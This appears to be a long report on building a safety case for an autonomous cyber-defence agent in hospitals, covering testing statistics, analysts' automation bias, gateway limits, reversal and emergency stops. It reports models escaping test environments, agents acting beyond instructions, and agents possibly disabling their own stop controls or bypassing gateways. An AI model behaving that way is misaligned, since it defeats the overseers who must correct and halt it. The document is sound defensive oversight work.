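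Suppose an unusual pattern of logins always leads the agent to disable the wrong account, and the pattern occurs by chance once in 50 years. A three-year trial would almost certainly miss this flaw. The flaw would hardly matter if the pattern only ever occurred by chance, but an attacker who discovered the pattern could produce it every night.

An attack can also change the mix of decisions the agent faces. Suppose two of its 60 daily decisions concern clinical servers. A clean 110-day trial then contains about 220 such decisions, so the upper bound on their rate of serious errors is 3/220, or 1.4%. That seems tolerable at two decisions a day, but during a ransomware outbreak the agent might face 200 in one night, and at that rate it could make almost three serious errors.

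*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that a finite assessment, however long, cannot rule out an attacker who waits until the system has passed before attacking it. The safety case should therefore present 3/n as a bound only for conditions like those in the trial, and use other arguments to address deliberate attacks on the agent.

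### The same agent in many hospitals

If 50 hospital groups ran the same agent, they could pool 65,700 decisions in 22 days. But the trial would cover only the attacks that occurred in those 22 days, however many hospitals took part. A low average error rate across 50 different networks could also hide one where the agent does badly.

Pooling also hides the risk that all 50 groups fail together. If each group has one serious wrong action a year and the errors are independent, there is about one a week across the country, and neighbouring hospitals can take the affected patients. If the errors have a common cause, as with the CrowdStrike update, all 50 may lose an essential service on the same day. The yearly total is 50 either way, and each group's own safety case would look the same, but when all the groups fail at once, neighbouring hospitals may be unable to help.

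Buying different agents would help less than one might expect. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which researchers had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to some inputs being harder than others. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so a second version is more likely to fail on it too. Two defence agents built on the same language model would have even more in common than those 27 programs.

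A single hospital group can't assess this risk from its own data. Somebody with a national view, such as a regulator or the health service, would have to find out how many hospitals depend on the same agent or model.

### How far testing can go

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, studied software whose failure could crash an aircraft. Such software may need a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers would have to run one copy for an average of 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see a single failure. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing can't establish reliability at that level.

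The hospital's target is much less demanding. One serious wrong action a year is about one in 8,760 hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. Testing for it is slow but possible. Testing soon becomes impractical as targets get stricter. A Level 4 agent allowed one serious wrong action a century would have to run for 300 years without one. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure networks, sets a target of damaging existing services in only about one run in 100,000, and no current system is near that. Demonstrating it would take 300,000 runs without such damage, or nearly 14 years at 60 runs a day.

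Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for some period without failure should expect only a 50% chance that it will run for the same length of time again without failure. For the hospital, a clean 110-day trial gives about a 23% chance that the agent will propose no serious wrong action in the following year. After three clean years, that chance is 75%.

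Repairing the agent during the trial doesn't avoid the problem. If it makes a serious error on day 90 and the vendor corrects the instructions, the correction may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that only another long run without a failure can give confidence in a repair. Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the common faults tend to appear first. In the military command system they examined, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

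### Adding other evidence to the tests

One reply to these results is that nobody judges a system by test results alone. Rushby combines a clean record with the assessor's prior confidence that the software has no relevant fault. Software without such a fault will never fail, and if there is a fault, the clean record limits how often it is likely to cause a failure. Rushby finds that when the prior confidence is at least 90%, a clean record about a tenth as long as the planned period of use is enough, even under worst-case assumptions about the fault. The operator can then approve a short period, add its results to the record and approve a longer one. Rushby argues that this explains how aircraft certification works in practice.

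By this rule, 110 clean days would support about three years of use, even at Level 4. But the group would need 90% confidence beforehand that the agent will never take a serious wrong action, and nobody has grounds for that much confidence in a language model. The method suits the simple parts of the system better, such as a permission setting that stops the agent from reaching the patient records server. Engineers can inspect such a setting and test it thoroughly.

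Littlewood and Strigini also found that combining tests with prior evidence helps only modestly unless the prior belief is very strong. There is reason to distrust such strong beliefs. Strigini observed in a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, that expensive analyses claiming very low accident probabilities are often wrong.

Other replies question how widely the limits apply. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, asks whether the extreme requirements are necessary. Under British nuclear guidance quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, designers could never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000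 demands, so they had to add separate protection.

Cheaper computing has removed part of the difficulty, because simulation now allows far more testing. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they accepted this but warned that the main doubt is then about the simulator and whatever decides if a result is correct. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

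The hospital group also doubts that its investigators will catch every error. If they recognise only 60% of the serious wrong actions in the shadow-running records, a 110-day trial in which they find none supports a limit of about 17 such actions a year, not ten. Graders can easily miss errors. For Huang's telephone agent, the benchmark's own scoring failed 231 of the 456 runs, but three further kinds of check raised the number with a suspected fault to 407.

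The safety case should keep such doubts separate from the 5% in the statistical bound. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend recording doubts about assumptions as defeaters and judging how much each one reduces confidence in the claim. Rushby combines doubts by adding them up, a cautious method taken from probability logic. If the group treats the 95% as a degree of belief and has a 10% doubt that the trial was representative, its total doubt is at most 15%, leaving at least 85% confidence.

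### Evidence belongs to one deployment

Huang's method for organising evidence first defines the deployment that the evidence is about, which consists of a language model, its instructions, the policy documents it follows, its tools, its permissions and its environment. Changing any of these creates a new deployment, and evidence from the old one carries over only if somebody can justify the transfer. After a model update, the count of trials may therefore have to restart from zero.

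Each requirement then goes into a ledger with one of three labels: established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. One rule for the telephone agent was never to restore a line after seeing that the customer's contract had ended. The agent broke this rule in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied. A filter that blocks the command would enforce the rule every time, provided every command passes through it. The agent with the filter is a new deployment, so the ledger lists the rule separately for each version, as established with the filter and not established without it. The old runs contain no evidence of what the agent does after the filter refuses a command.

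The rule is strict, since even a small edit to the instructions counts as a new deployment. It still seems the right starting point for a defence agent, because the group must explain why a change is harmless. It also rules out relying on a vendor's results from another hospital, unless the vendor can show that the differences between the two networks don't matter.

The rule also applies to the group's own shadow running. The agent's accounts could not change anything during the trial but can in service, so its permissions differ and the live agent is a new deployment. The group can argue that the agent's first decision in an incident depends only on what it reads, which is the same in the trial and in service. That argument doesn't cover later decisions, so only a few of the 7,200 decisions would count as evidence for Level 4.

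## Relying on people to catch mistakes

The hospital group assumes that its analysts stop 89% (eight in nine) of the agent's serious wrong actions before they do harm. Shadow running can't test this assumed catch rate.

To stop a wrong action, an analyst has to see it, have time to consider it, recognise that it is wrong, and be willing to overrule the agent. The catch rate is therefore the product of four probabilities, each measured among the cases where the earlier conditions hold. Suppose an analyst sees 98% of wrong actions, has time to consider 95% of those, recognises 80% of those as wrong, and overrules the agent in 90% of the cases she recognises. The catch rate is then 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90, or 67%, even though each probability is at least 80%. If all four were equal, each would have to be about 97% for the catch rate to reach eight in nine (89%).

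### How much time attackers leave

Ransomware attacks often involve two groups, one that breaks in and another that takes over the access and does the damage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The median time between the break-in and the hand-over was 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools as it breaks in. Defenders have lost the hours they had to clean up a minor infection before the more dangerous group arrived, although the damage itself still takes longer than 22 seconds.

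Other intruders are slow. In the same investigations, intruders spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone noticed, and a median of 122 days in espionage cases.

AI can shorten the time between an attacker's moves. *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina that CrowdStrike traced. The attacker's AI agent changed tactics 29 seconds after a firewall or access control blocked it. Seventeen minutes later, it had copied five scrambled passwords from the server that controls logins for the whole network. An analyst who takes ten minutes over each decision would have completed only one in that time.

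CrowdStrike sells defensive software, and this was a single attack. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that Microsoft, another vendor, also estimates that attackers using AI need minutes after a break-in. But *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that human operators still drive most of the attacks tracked by the security firm Rapid7, and that AI appeared in only 8% of its incidents. The safety case should therefore specify how long an analyst may take for each kind of attack, since no single limit suits both espionage and ransomware.

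### Forty proposals in an hour

On an ordinary day, the hospital group's analysts could review all 60 decisions. At ten minutes each, this would take ten hours of analyst time, spread over a day and a night. Ten minutes is realistic. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an AI assistant they built for a university's security operations centre. Analysts took a median of 11.5 minutes from loading a ticket (the record of one alert) into the assistant to closing it, including any interruptions.

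Suppose ransomware breaks out at night and the agent makes 40 proposals in an hour, all needing approval. The two analysts decide 12 of them in that hour and take another 2 hours and 20 minutes to decide the other 28. The last decision therefore comes more than two hours after the proposal, much longer than the 17 minutes the attacker in Argentina needed.

To keep up, the group would need seven analysts on duty, or its two analysts would have to spend three minutes on each proposal instead of ten. They are more likely to hurry, because that needs no extra budget. The log would then be misleading, because 40 approvals within the hour would look better than the record of a team that took proper care. The analysts could review proposals for the clinical servers first, but ransomware would keep spreading through the office computers while those proposals waited.

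Analysts also have to review the proposals alongside their other work. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, cites a survey in which two-thirds of security operations centre teams could not keep up with alerts, and adds that many organisations never investigate nearly half of their alerts. A notice that the agent has just isolated a computer would add to that workload.

### What analysts do with a wrong verdict

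Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. An analyst makes an error of commission by approving an unwarranted isolation, and an error of omission by ignoring an attack because the agent dismissed it.

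*ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга* (Antipov, 2026), published on the Russian site SecurityLab in October 2026, reported that analysts who were given an AI verdict of "safe" missed three times as many attacks as analysts working without the AI. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a randomised trial at Microsoft with a closely matching figure, which is probably the source.

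Bono recruited 167 professional security analysts and asked each to sort 25 emails, which Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, into malicious and not malicious. One group of 56 saw the verdicts of Microsoft's AI agent and its reasons, and a group of 52 worked without the agent. The other 59 saw their emails in the agent's order but not its verdicts. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by reversing verdicts and attaching plausible justifications. Each analyst's 25 emails included one attack that the agent called harmless and one harmless email that it called malicious.

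| The agent's false verdict | Analysts who saw it and made the same mistake | Analysts without the agent who made that mistake |
|---|---|---|
| "Not malicious", about a real attack | 46% | 17% |
| "Malicious", about a harmless email | 54% | 48% |

The ratio in the first row is 2.7, which rounds to three. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the percentages represent about 26 of 56 analysts and 9 of 52. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but the true ratio could be well below or above 2.7.

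The second row matters more for the hospital group's main claim, because a serious wrong action usually starts when the agent wrongly detects an attack. The gap between 54% and 48% could easily be due to chance, and Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts. That seems fair, but a safety case needs the catch rate, which was only 46% in this trial. If the hospital's analysts did no better, nine serious wrong proposals a year would lead to about five serious wrong actions instead of one.

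Analysts who approve a defence agent's actions might do better than the analysts in Bono's study. Bono's scoring gave four points for spotting a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one, which rewarded analysts for calling doubtful emails malicious. An analyst who knows that approving an action will take patient records offline has a reason to treat doubtful cases as harmless.

The first row affects the group's second claim, that its total losses are lower with the agent than without it. If the agent dismisses a real attack and the analysts then look less carefully, they may miss it when they would have found it without the agent.

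### Whether analysts can tell

Some wrong proposals would get through even if the analysts ignored the agent's opinion. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that investigate security incidents, experienced analysts typically reject 70–80% of false alarms when they are short of time and information. The group's 89%, before any automation bias, is above that range. The agent's mistakes may also be harder to spot than ordinary false alarms, because whatever misled the agent can mislead the analyst too.

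Analysts have local knowledge that an agent lacks. In Banstola and colleagues' study, the assistant could not decide about 15 alerts on a type of hidden connection that looks suspicious on most networks. The analysts closed them as harmless because they knew that students at the university often set up such connections. Similarly, a hospital analyst may know that radiology moves its archive on the first Sunday of the month, but agency staff on their first night shift would not.

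The form of the evidence also matters. Banstola and colleagues' assistant at first reported its findings as text, and analysts barely used it. They used it more after the researchers added screenshots of the original sources, which the language model could not have made up. The assistant once invented a suspicious web address that looked no different from a real one in its report. The analyst found out by asking where the address had come from. The hospital group's approval screen should therefore show the original log entries beside the agent's summary, along with the services that depend on the machine.

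### Experts, novices and good agents

Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, while the share for inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

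A *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that many experiments showing automation bias used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real work. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students tended to disagree with security recommendations when they came from an AI. Such distrust helps people catch more mistakes, but it also leads them to reject actions that would have stopped an attack.

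Bono's trial is stronger evidence than the student experiment because its participants were professionals doing a familiar task. But none of these studies measured how often analysts stop an unwarranted response action on a live network, and no other published experiment appears to have done so. Practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance on language models as a greater concern than hallucinations, and the paper calls for experiments on analysts under time pressure.

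People also tend to check an agent less carefully as it improves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a review which found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. This can cancel out an improvement. Suppose the hospital's agent proposes nine serious wrong actions a year and the analysts stop eight. If a new version proposes only six, but the analysts see fewer mistakes and now stop only five, one still gets through each year.

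### How often people approve without changes

The largest set of figures on approvals comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That figure alone does not show that users are careless, because most requests are probably safe. If the hospital's agent proposed nine serious wrong actions among 21,900 decisions, an analyst who stopped only those nine would approve 99.96% of the decisions.

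Anthropic tested how often people stop a clearly dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and replaced one request partway through each session with such a command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. They stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

These percentages may not apply directly to a hospital. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing human approval with an automated check it had built. The decline within a session is still worrying for a Level 2 agent, because an analyst on a long night shift could easily give more than 50 approvals.

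The analysts studied by Banstola and colleagues were much less compliant. They used the assistant's text in 91% of 108 reports but kept its verdict in only 67%. In 38 cases the assistant judged the alert harmless, so there was no action to reject. It recommended an action in the other 70, and the analysts deleted 34 of those recommendations, two of them because somebody had already taken the action. The analysts were experienced volunteers using an unofficial tool at their own risk, and the researchers think official approval might change how much analysts trust it.

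The two studies also differ in what people had to do. The university's assistant could only read data and draft reports, which is Level 1, so a recommendation took effect only if an analyst acted on it. The coding agent acted once a person clicked to approve, as at Level 2. This difference may explain part of the gap between the results, though no study has compared the two Levels using the same analysts and agent.

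### What fails at each Level

| Level | Sees the action | Has time | Can judge it | Will overrule the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, because she has to carry it out | Yes, though the attack continues meanwhile | Only as well as the evidence allows | Usually, since doing nothing is enough |
| 2 | Yes, because the agent asks | Not in a surge | Only as well as the evidence allows | Less and less as approval becomes a habit |
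| 3 | Only if she is watching | Often not, because the action has already taken effect | In a hurry, with the damage perhaps already visible | Only if she is ready to undo a possible defence |
| 4 | No | No | Only afterwards | Only afterwards |

At Level 1, judgement is the weakest of the four needs. The analyst sets the pace and sees every step, but if the agent's summary is wrong and she checks nothing else, she will carry out the mistake herself.

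At Level 2, analysts don't have enough time to check the agent's requests during a surge, and they lose the willingness to check them during the long quiet periods between surges. Reducing the number of requests helps with both problems, while hiring more analysts helps only with the lack of time.

At Level 3, the first thing people lack is time. The group counts an interruption to an essential service as serious once it lasts ten minutes. If the agent blocks the outside laboratory's address at 3:00, results stop arriving. An analyst who notices at 3:02 and takes her usual ten minutes to decide will not finish until 3:12, which is too late even if she has no other work waiting. The group can claim a useful catch rate at Level 3 only for mistakes that somebody can recognise and reverse within those ten minutes.

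Overruling the agent also takes more effort at Level 3, because a wrong action stands unless the analyst intervenes, whereas at Level 1 doing nothing is enough to stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. An analyst who reconnects an isolated computer also takes responsibility for whatever that computer does next.

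At Level 4 the catch rate is zero, though the morning review may prevent a repeat of the mistake.

### Whether people need to check every action

One answer to these problems is to have people oversee rules and exceptions instead of single actions, much as Kott wants people to set an agent's goals and limits beforehand. Anthropic's figures give this some support. Users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents but only 3% of its individual requests, so they evidently think harder about a plan. (They may reject many plans as a matter of taste, so 39% isn't a catch rate.)

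The hospital's analysts could spend an hour each week reviewing a rule such as "isolate an office computer that shows signs of ransomware, unless it is on the pharmacy's list", which is probably a better use of their time than approving the same isolation forty times. However, a mistake in the rule affects every action taken under it, and no analyst considers each individual computer. The safety case can use the review as a reason to expect fewer wrong actions, but can't also count the review towards the catch rate.

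Overseeing exceptions has a different weakness, because the agent decides which cases to refer. If it makes nine serious mistakes a year but has doubts about only six of them, and refers only the cases it doubts, even perfect analysts can catch at most six of the nine because they never see the other three.

Some attacks also leave enough time for review. A ten-minute delay makes little difference when a spy has been in the network for 122 days. But Mandiant's figures measure the time before discovery, and an intruder who realises that defenders have found him may speed up. Defenders also can't always tell from the first alert which kind of attacker they face. The group can reasonably require approval when the evidence suggests slow theft, provided the agent asks again if the attacker speeds up.

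The most serious objection to human review is that analysts make mistakes too. The agent tested in *SIR-Bench* detected 97.1% of real attacks, while experienced analysts typically detect 85–90%. It rejected 73.4% of false alarms, which is within the human range. The human figures come from operational data, so the agent and the analysts were not assessed on the same test. Still, an analyst who overrules such an agent may often be wrong.

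*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models this trade-off mathematically. When analysts review few alerts, the system acts on 97.1% of attacks and 12.6% of harmless events. When they review every alert, it acts on only 0.7% of harmless events, but it also acts on fewer attacks (88.5%) because the analysts wrongly dismiss some real ones. The 0.7% is probably optimistic because it implies that reviewers reject 95% of the false alarms, which the system raises on 14.3% of harmless events. If they rejected 75%, the middle of the range in *SIR-Bench*, the system would act on 3.6% of harmless events, and the benefit of full review would be smaller.

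A second program could do the checking instead of a person. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. The human testers stopped only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. Human approval therefore added almost nothing for commands that are dangerous on any computer.

The result is less relevant to mistakes that depend on local facts. If the inventory left out the pharmacy's label printer, neither program would have any information about it, but an analyst might. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. For the hospital group, this suggests using an automated check for routine proposals and having analysts review only the few that affect essential services. The group would then need separate evidence of what share of mistakes the automated check and the analysts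 each catch.

### Measuring the catch rate

The best evidence that analysts catch the agent's mistakes is a test with planted proposals. Somebody outside the team writes proposals for serious wrong actions and mixes them in with the real ones. If an analyst approves one, the system records the approval but doesn't carry out the action. The analysts should know that such tests take place, but not when.

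Planted proposals need to look like the agent's real mistakes. The hospital can take examples from shadow running and word them using Bono's method of attaching a plausible reason to a false verdict. Anthropic's testers missed commands that were clearly dangerous, so a hospital that plants only absurd proposals, such as wiping every server, will learn little about whether its staff catch subtler errors.

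The number of tests follows from the same reasoning as the length of the trial. If analysts stop eight in nine wrong proposals, the chance that they stop n planted ones in a row is (8/9)ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 26. The group can therefore claim with 95% confidence that its analysts stop at least eight in nine if they stop all 26 planted proposals. If they miss one, the group needs a test of 41 proposals to make the same claim. A good team may well fail the shorter test, since analysts who stop 95% of wrong proposals have only about a 26% chance of stopping 26 in a row.

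At one a week, planting 26 wrong proposals takes six months. Planting them faster would distort the result, because people look harder for something they meet more often. Even one a week makes serious wrong proposals almost seven times as common as the nine a year the group expects. The group can deal with this by continuing the tests for as long as the agent runs, so that the extra alertness is part of the safeguard and the measured rate applies to the conditions in which the analysts actually work.

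The tests have to cover busy hours as well as quiet ones. Suppose analysts stop 95% of wrong proposals in normal conditions but only 40% in a surge. If surges take up 1% of the year, the catch rate averaged over time is 94%. But an agent is more likely to make mistakes in the confusion of an attack. If half of its serious wrong proposals come during surges, the true catch rate is about 68%. The group should therefore run exercises with forty proposals in an hour, and weight the results for normal and surge conditions by the share of the agent's mistakes that occurred in each during shadow running.

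For each missed mistake, the log should record whether the analyst opened the proposal, how long she spent on it and which records she checked. If nobody opened it, that suggests a shortage of staff. If she approved it after four seconds, habit is the likely cause. One remedy is to have her record her own judgement before she sees the agent's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance, but it takes time that analysts may not have during a surge. If she investigated for ten minutes and still approved the proposal, she probably lacked information, and a better inventory would help more than a warning to be careful.

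The group should also count how often analysts reject proposals that later prove correct. Otherwise an analyst who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate while the attackers went unopposed.

At Level 3, testers send analysts a false notice that the agent has already acted, then measure how long it takes an analyst to start reversing the action. A reversal that would have come too late counts as a miss.

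The measured rate applies only to the team and agent tested. Analysts who worked with Mohsin and colleagues' AI assistant checked everything by hand at first and relied on it more as they gained experience, so a test in the first month will probably overstate the rate. The group needs to repeat the tests after a model update, a change to the approval screen or a large turnover of night staff.

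## Relying on permissions, limits and reversal

Because analysts will miss some of the agent's mistakes, the hospital group also needs limits that hold whatever the agent decides.

Most of these limits belong in a gateway, a small program between the agent and the security tools that checks each command and either forwards or refuses it. The agent's own instructions are a poor place for them. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that the agency warns an agent on a long task may lose important constraints when its software condenses the record of what it has done. An instruction such as "ask before isolating a clinical server" could be lost during an incident, but the gateway would still refuse the command.

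### Seven limits and their tests

Each limit supports a narrow claim, which is much easier to test than the agent's judgement. The figures are invented.

| Limit | Claim it supports | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent's accounts cannot wipe a machine or edit the log | Log in with those accounts and try |
| List of allowed actions | Only the four response actions the agent may carry out reach the tools | Send the gateway unlisted, malformed and combined commands |
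| Protected machines | The agent cannot isolate a clinical server without an analyst's approval | Request the isolation of every server on the list, then look for essential machines missing from it |
| Cap on actions | The agent isolates at most five office computers an hour | Send forty requests at once, from several copies of the agent |
| Automatic expiry | An isolation ends after 30 minutes unless an analyst extends it | Isolate a spare computer, switch the agent off and wait |
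| Tested restoration | Staff can rebuild a wiped machine within four hours | Rebuild machines from backup against the clock |
| Emergency stop | Any analyst on duty can halt the agent within a minute, and the agent cannot prevent it | Use it without warning during a busy exercise |

Most of these tests take an afternoon, but restoration needs to be tested more times because a backup can fail in many ways. By the 3/n rule, 30 successful rebuilds in a row give 95% confidence that fewer than one in ten will fail.

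The limits are not independent. If the protected list and the cap both take their categories from the group's inventory, one wrong entry can defeat both.

### The worst hour

Suppose the agent goes wrong at 3:00 and isolates healthy office computers as fast as the gateway allows. It isolates five immediately, the gateway blocks the sixth, and all five come back online at 3:30. Staff lose 5 × 30 = 150 minutes of computer time in that hour, and no more than five machines are offline at the same time. Without the cap, the same fault could disconnect every office computer in the group.

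That answer depends on how the gateway counts isolations. If the count restarts on the hour, the agent can isolate five computers at 2:59 and five more at 3:00, which doubles the damage. To prevent this, the cap has to apply to any 60-minute period.

The agent could also isolate the same computer again as soon as it comes back online. Two isolations an hour keep one computer offline continuously, so a cap of five an hour lets the agent keep two computers offline all night and a third offline for half the night. The group can prevent this by requiring an analyst's approval for a second isolation of the same computer.

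Capping how fast the agent isolates computers doesn't limit the total number it can isolate either. At Level 3, an analyst who notices the fault and stops the agent within ten minutes limits the damage to five computers. At Level 4, with nobody watching from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m., the agent could isolate fifty. That would exceed the group's limit of twenty office computers for a single error, so the gateway needs a second cap that halts isolations at twenty until a person has checked them.

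Neither cap prevents a serious wrong action. If one of the five computers also runs the emergency telephone line, half an hour offline is well over the ten minutes the group counts as serious, and the agent has used up its allowance for the year. Releasing computers after nine minutes would avoid that, but a computer would then be back online before an analyst who takes ten minutes had reached a decision.

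If the attack is real and 40 computers are infected, the agent isolates five and leaves 35 for the analysts, who need almost three hours to work through them. The first five are still infected when they return to the network after half an hour.

Automatic release can contradict the rule the agent used to isolate a computer. In the earlier example, an alert with a 4% chance of being real justified isolating an office computer. If nobody has looked at the computer half an hour later, and the same costs apply, releasing it has an expected cost of 0.04 × £49,500 = £1,980, while keeping it isolated has an expected cost of 0.96 × £500 = £480. Automatic release therefore supports the main claim, about serious wrong actions, but weakens the claim that the agent reduces total losses. One compromise is a partial release, in which the computer can reach patient records and its printer but no other desktop,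 though an infected computer could still attack whatever it can reach.

### Which actions can be undone

Reversing a command doesn't always reverse its effects. The table runs from the easiest action to undo to the hardest.

| Action | Reversing the command | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office computer | A timer can do it | Lost working time |
| Block an outside address | A timer can do it | Messages that the sender has to send again |
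| Disable an account | An analyst can do it in minutes | Overnight jobs that failed and need rerunning |
| Isolate a clinical server | An analyst can reconnect it in minutes | Hours of paper notes to type in, and any harm to patients |
| Wipe a machine | Staff can rebuild it only from a backup | Lost evidence, and any data since the last backup |
| Read logs | Nothing on the network to reverse | Private data that the model's supplier has already received |

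Reading logs is the only action the group placed at Level 4. It comes last because nobody can get data back once it has left the hospital. Running the model on the hospital's own computers would remove that problem.

The group can make wiping mostly reversible by having a technician replace the disk and store the old one instead of erasing it. This preserves both the evidence and the data for the price of a new disk.

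The gateway should also record the state of whatever it is about to change. A disabled account may have belonged to several groups, each with its own access rights. If the tool removes those memberships and nobody has a list of them, the doctor can log in again but can't open any records.

At Level 3 an analyst can start a reversal, but at Level 4 only a timer can. A response action is therefore a reasonable candidate for Level 4 only if a timer can safely undo it. In this table, only the actions on office computers and outside addresses meet that condition.

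### Stopping the agent

On 20 August 2026 the NCSC published interim advice on agents that act with significant autonomy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice followed several incidents. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* cites a government-backed assessment in July that found agents had taken autonomous actions involving real people or organisations in 19 instances across 10 evaluation runs.

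The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. As Turner reports, the NCSC warns that stopping the agent's process may not be enough, and that they may also need to restrict its network access quickly and cut its communications with the underlying model.

In the hospital, for example, if an analyst only stops the process, commands the agent has already sent may still be waiting in the security tools, and a scheduled task it created may still run. Cutting the link to the model prevents new decisions but leaves the old commands in place. The emergency stop should therefore end the process, close the gateway, clear the waiting commands and cancel the agent's logins.

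The stop control also has to work when the agent has gone badly wrong. An agent that can isolate office computers and disable accounts might isolate the analyst's computer or disable the login she needs to stop it. The control therefore needs a separate login and a separate machine that the agent can't affect. The timers that release isolated computers also have to run separately from the agent. Otherwise, stopping the agent would stop the timers too, and the computers would stay isolated until somebody remembered them.

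At Level 4 nobody is there to use the stop, so the gateway has to trigger it under conditions the group sets in advance, such as three refused commands in ten minutes or any attempt to edit the log. These triggers will sometimes fire during a real attack, and the fixed playbooks must then take over.

The NCSC also suggests organisations may want to run agents only in office hours at first, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. This is sound advice, but it delays using the agent at night, when the hospital needs it most.

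### The American practices of October 2026

In October 2026 the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies add that it may also apply to those that deploy them. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reports that "super intelligence" is the American government's preferred term for AI, and links the document to a summer in which several companies' models escaped from test environments and broke into real organisations.

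Much of the agencies' technical advice matches the hospital's limits. They recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires, sending its network traffic through a monitored gateway with a strict list of permitted connections, and building ways to block or terminate its activity quickly. They also want a written policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, and systems that enforce the policy automatically, which a Level 4 stop would need.

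NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. A limit that would stop a careless program may therefore not stop a capable agent pursuing its task. The agencies recommend that both people and AI systems try to break the controls before anyone relies on them. They recommend using AI systems for this only where actions beyond their scope couldn't harm critical systems. The hospital would therefore use AI to attack the gateway on the copy of the network, and leave tests on the live network to people.

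Johnson adds that the agencies want "shut down policies" that govern when to take a model offline, and want executives more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart. A hospital can't wait for its chief executive to approve every stop, but it can let any analyst stop the agent at once and require a senior manager to approve the restart, since a needless stop usually does less harm than a hasty restart.

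The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. An attempt by the agent to bypass the gateway would count as one. The group should investigate these attempts because it can learn from them how the agent behaves when it meets a limit, without anyone having been harmed.

The definition of an incident fits the hospital less well. It covers significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies or controls. If the agent proposes isolating a healthy clinical server and an analyst approves, the action is a serious mistake but not an incident, because the agent has broken no rule. The definition also excludes actions that an attacker induces by planting text, because the agencies treat them as instructed. A hospital could therefore report no incidents for a year even if the agent had interrupted access to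 patient records several times. The practices help to show that an agent stays inside its limits, but the group has to show separately that the limits are tight enough.

### Checking permitted actions formally

A gateway can be simple enough for a computer to check completely. Suppose whether it allows a request depends on four facts: which of the four actions the agent requests, whether the target is on the protected list, whether an analyst has approved, and how many isolations (zero to five) the agent has made in the past hour. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 96 cases. A program can confirm in an instant that none of them lets the agent isolate a protected machine without approval. This covers all the millions of sequences of actions that might have led to the request, because the gateway's decision depends only on those four facts. The result holds only if the protected list is correct and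 every command passes through the gateway.

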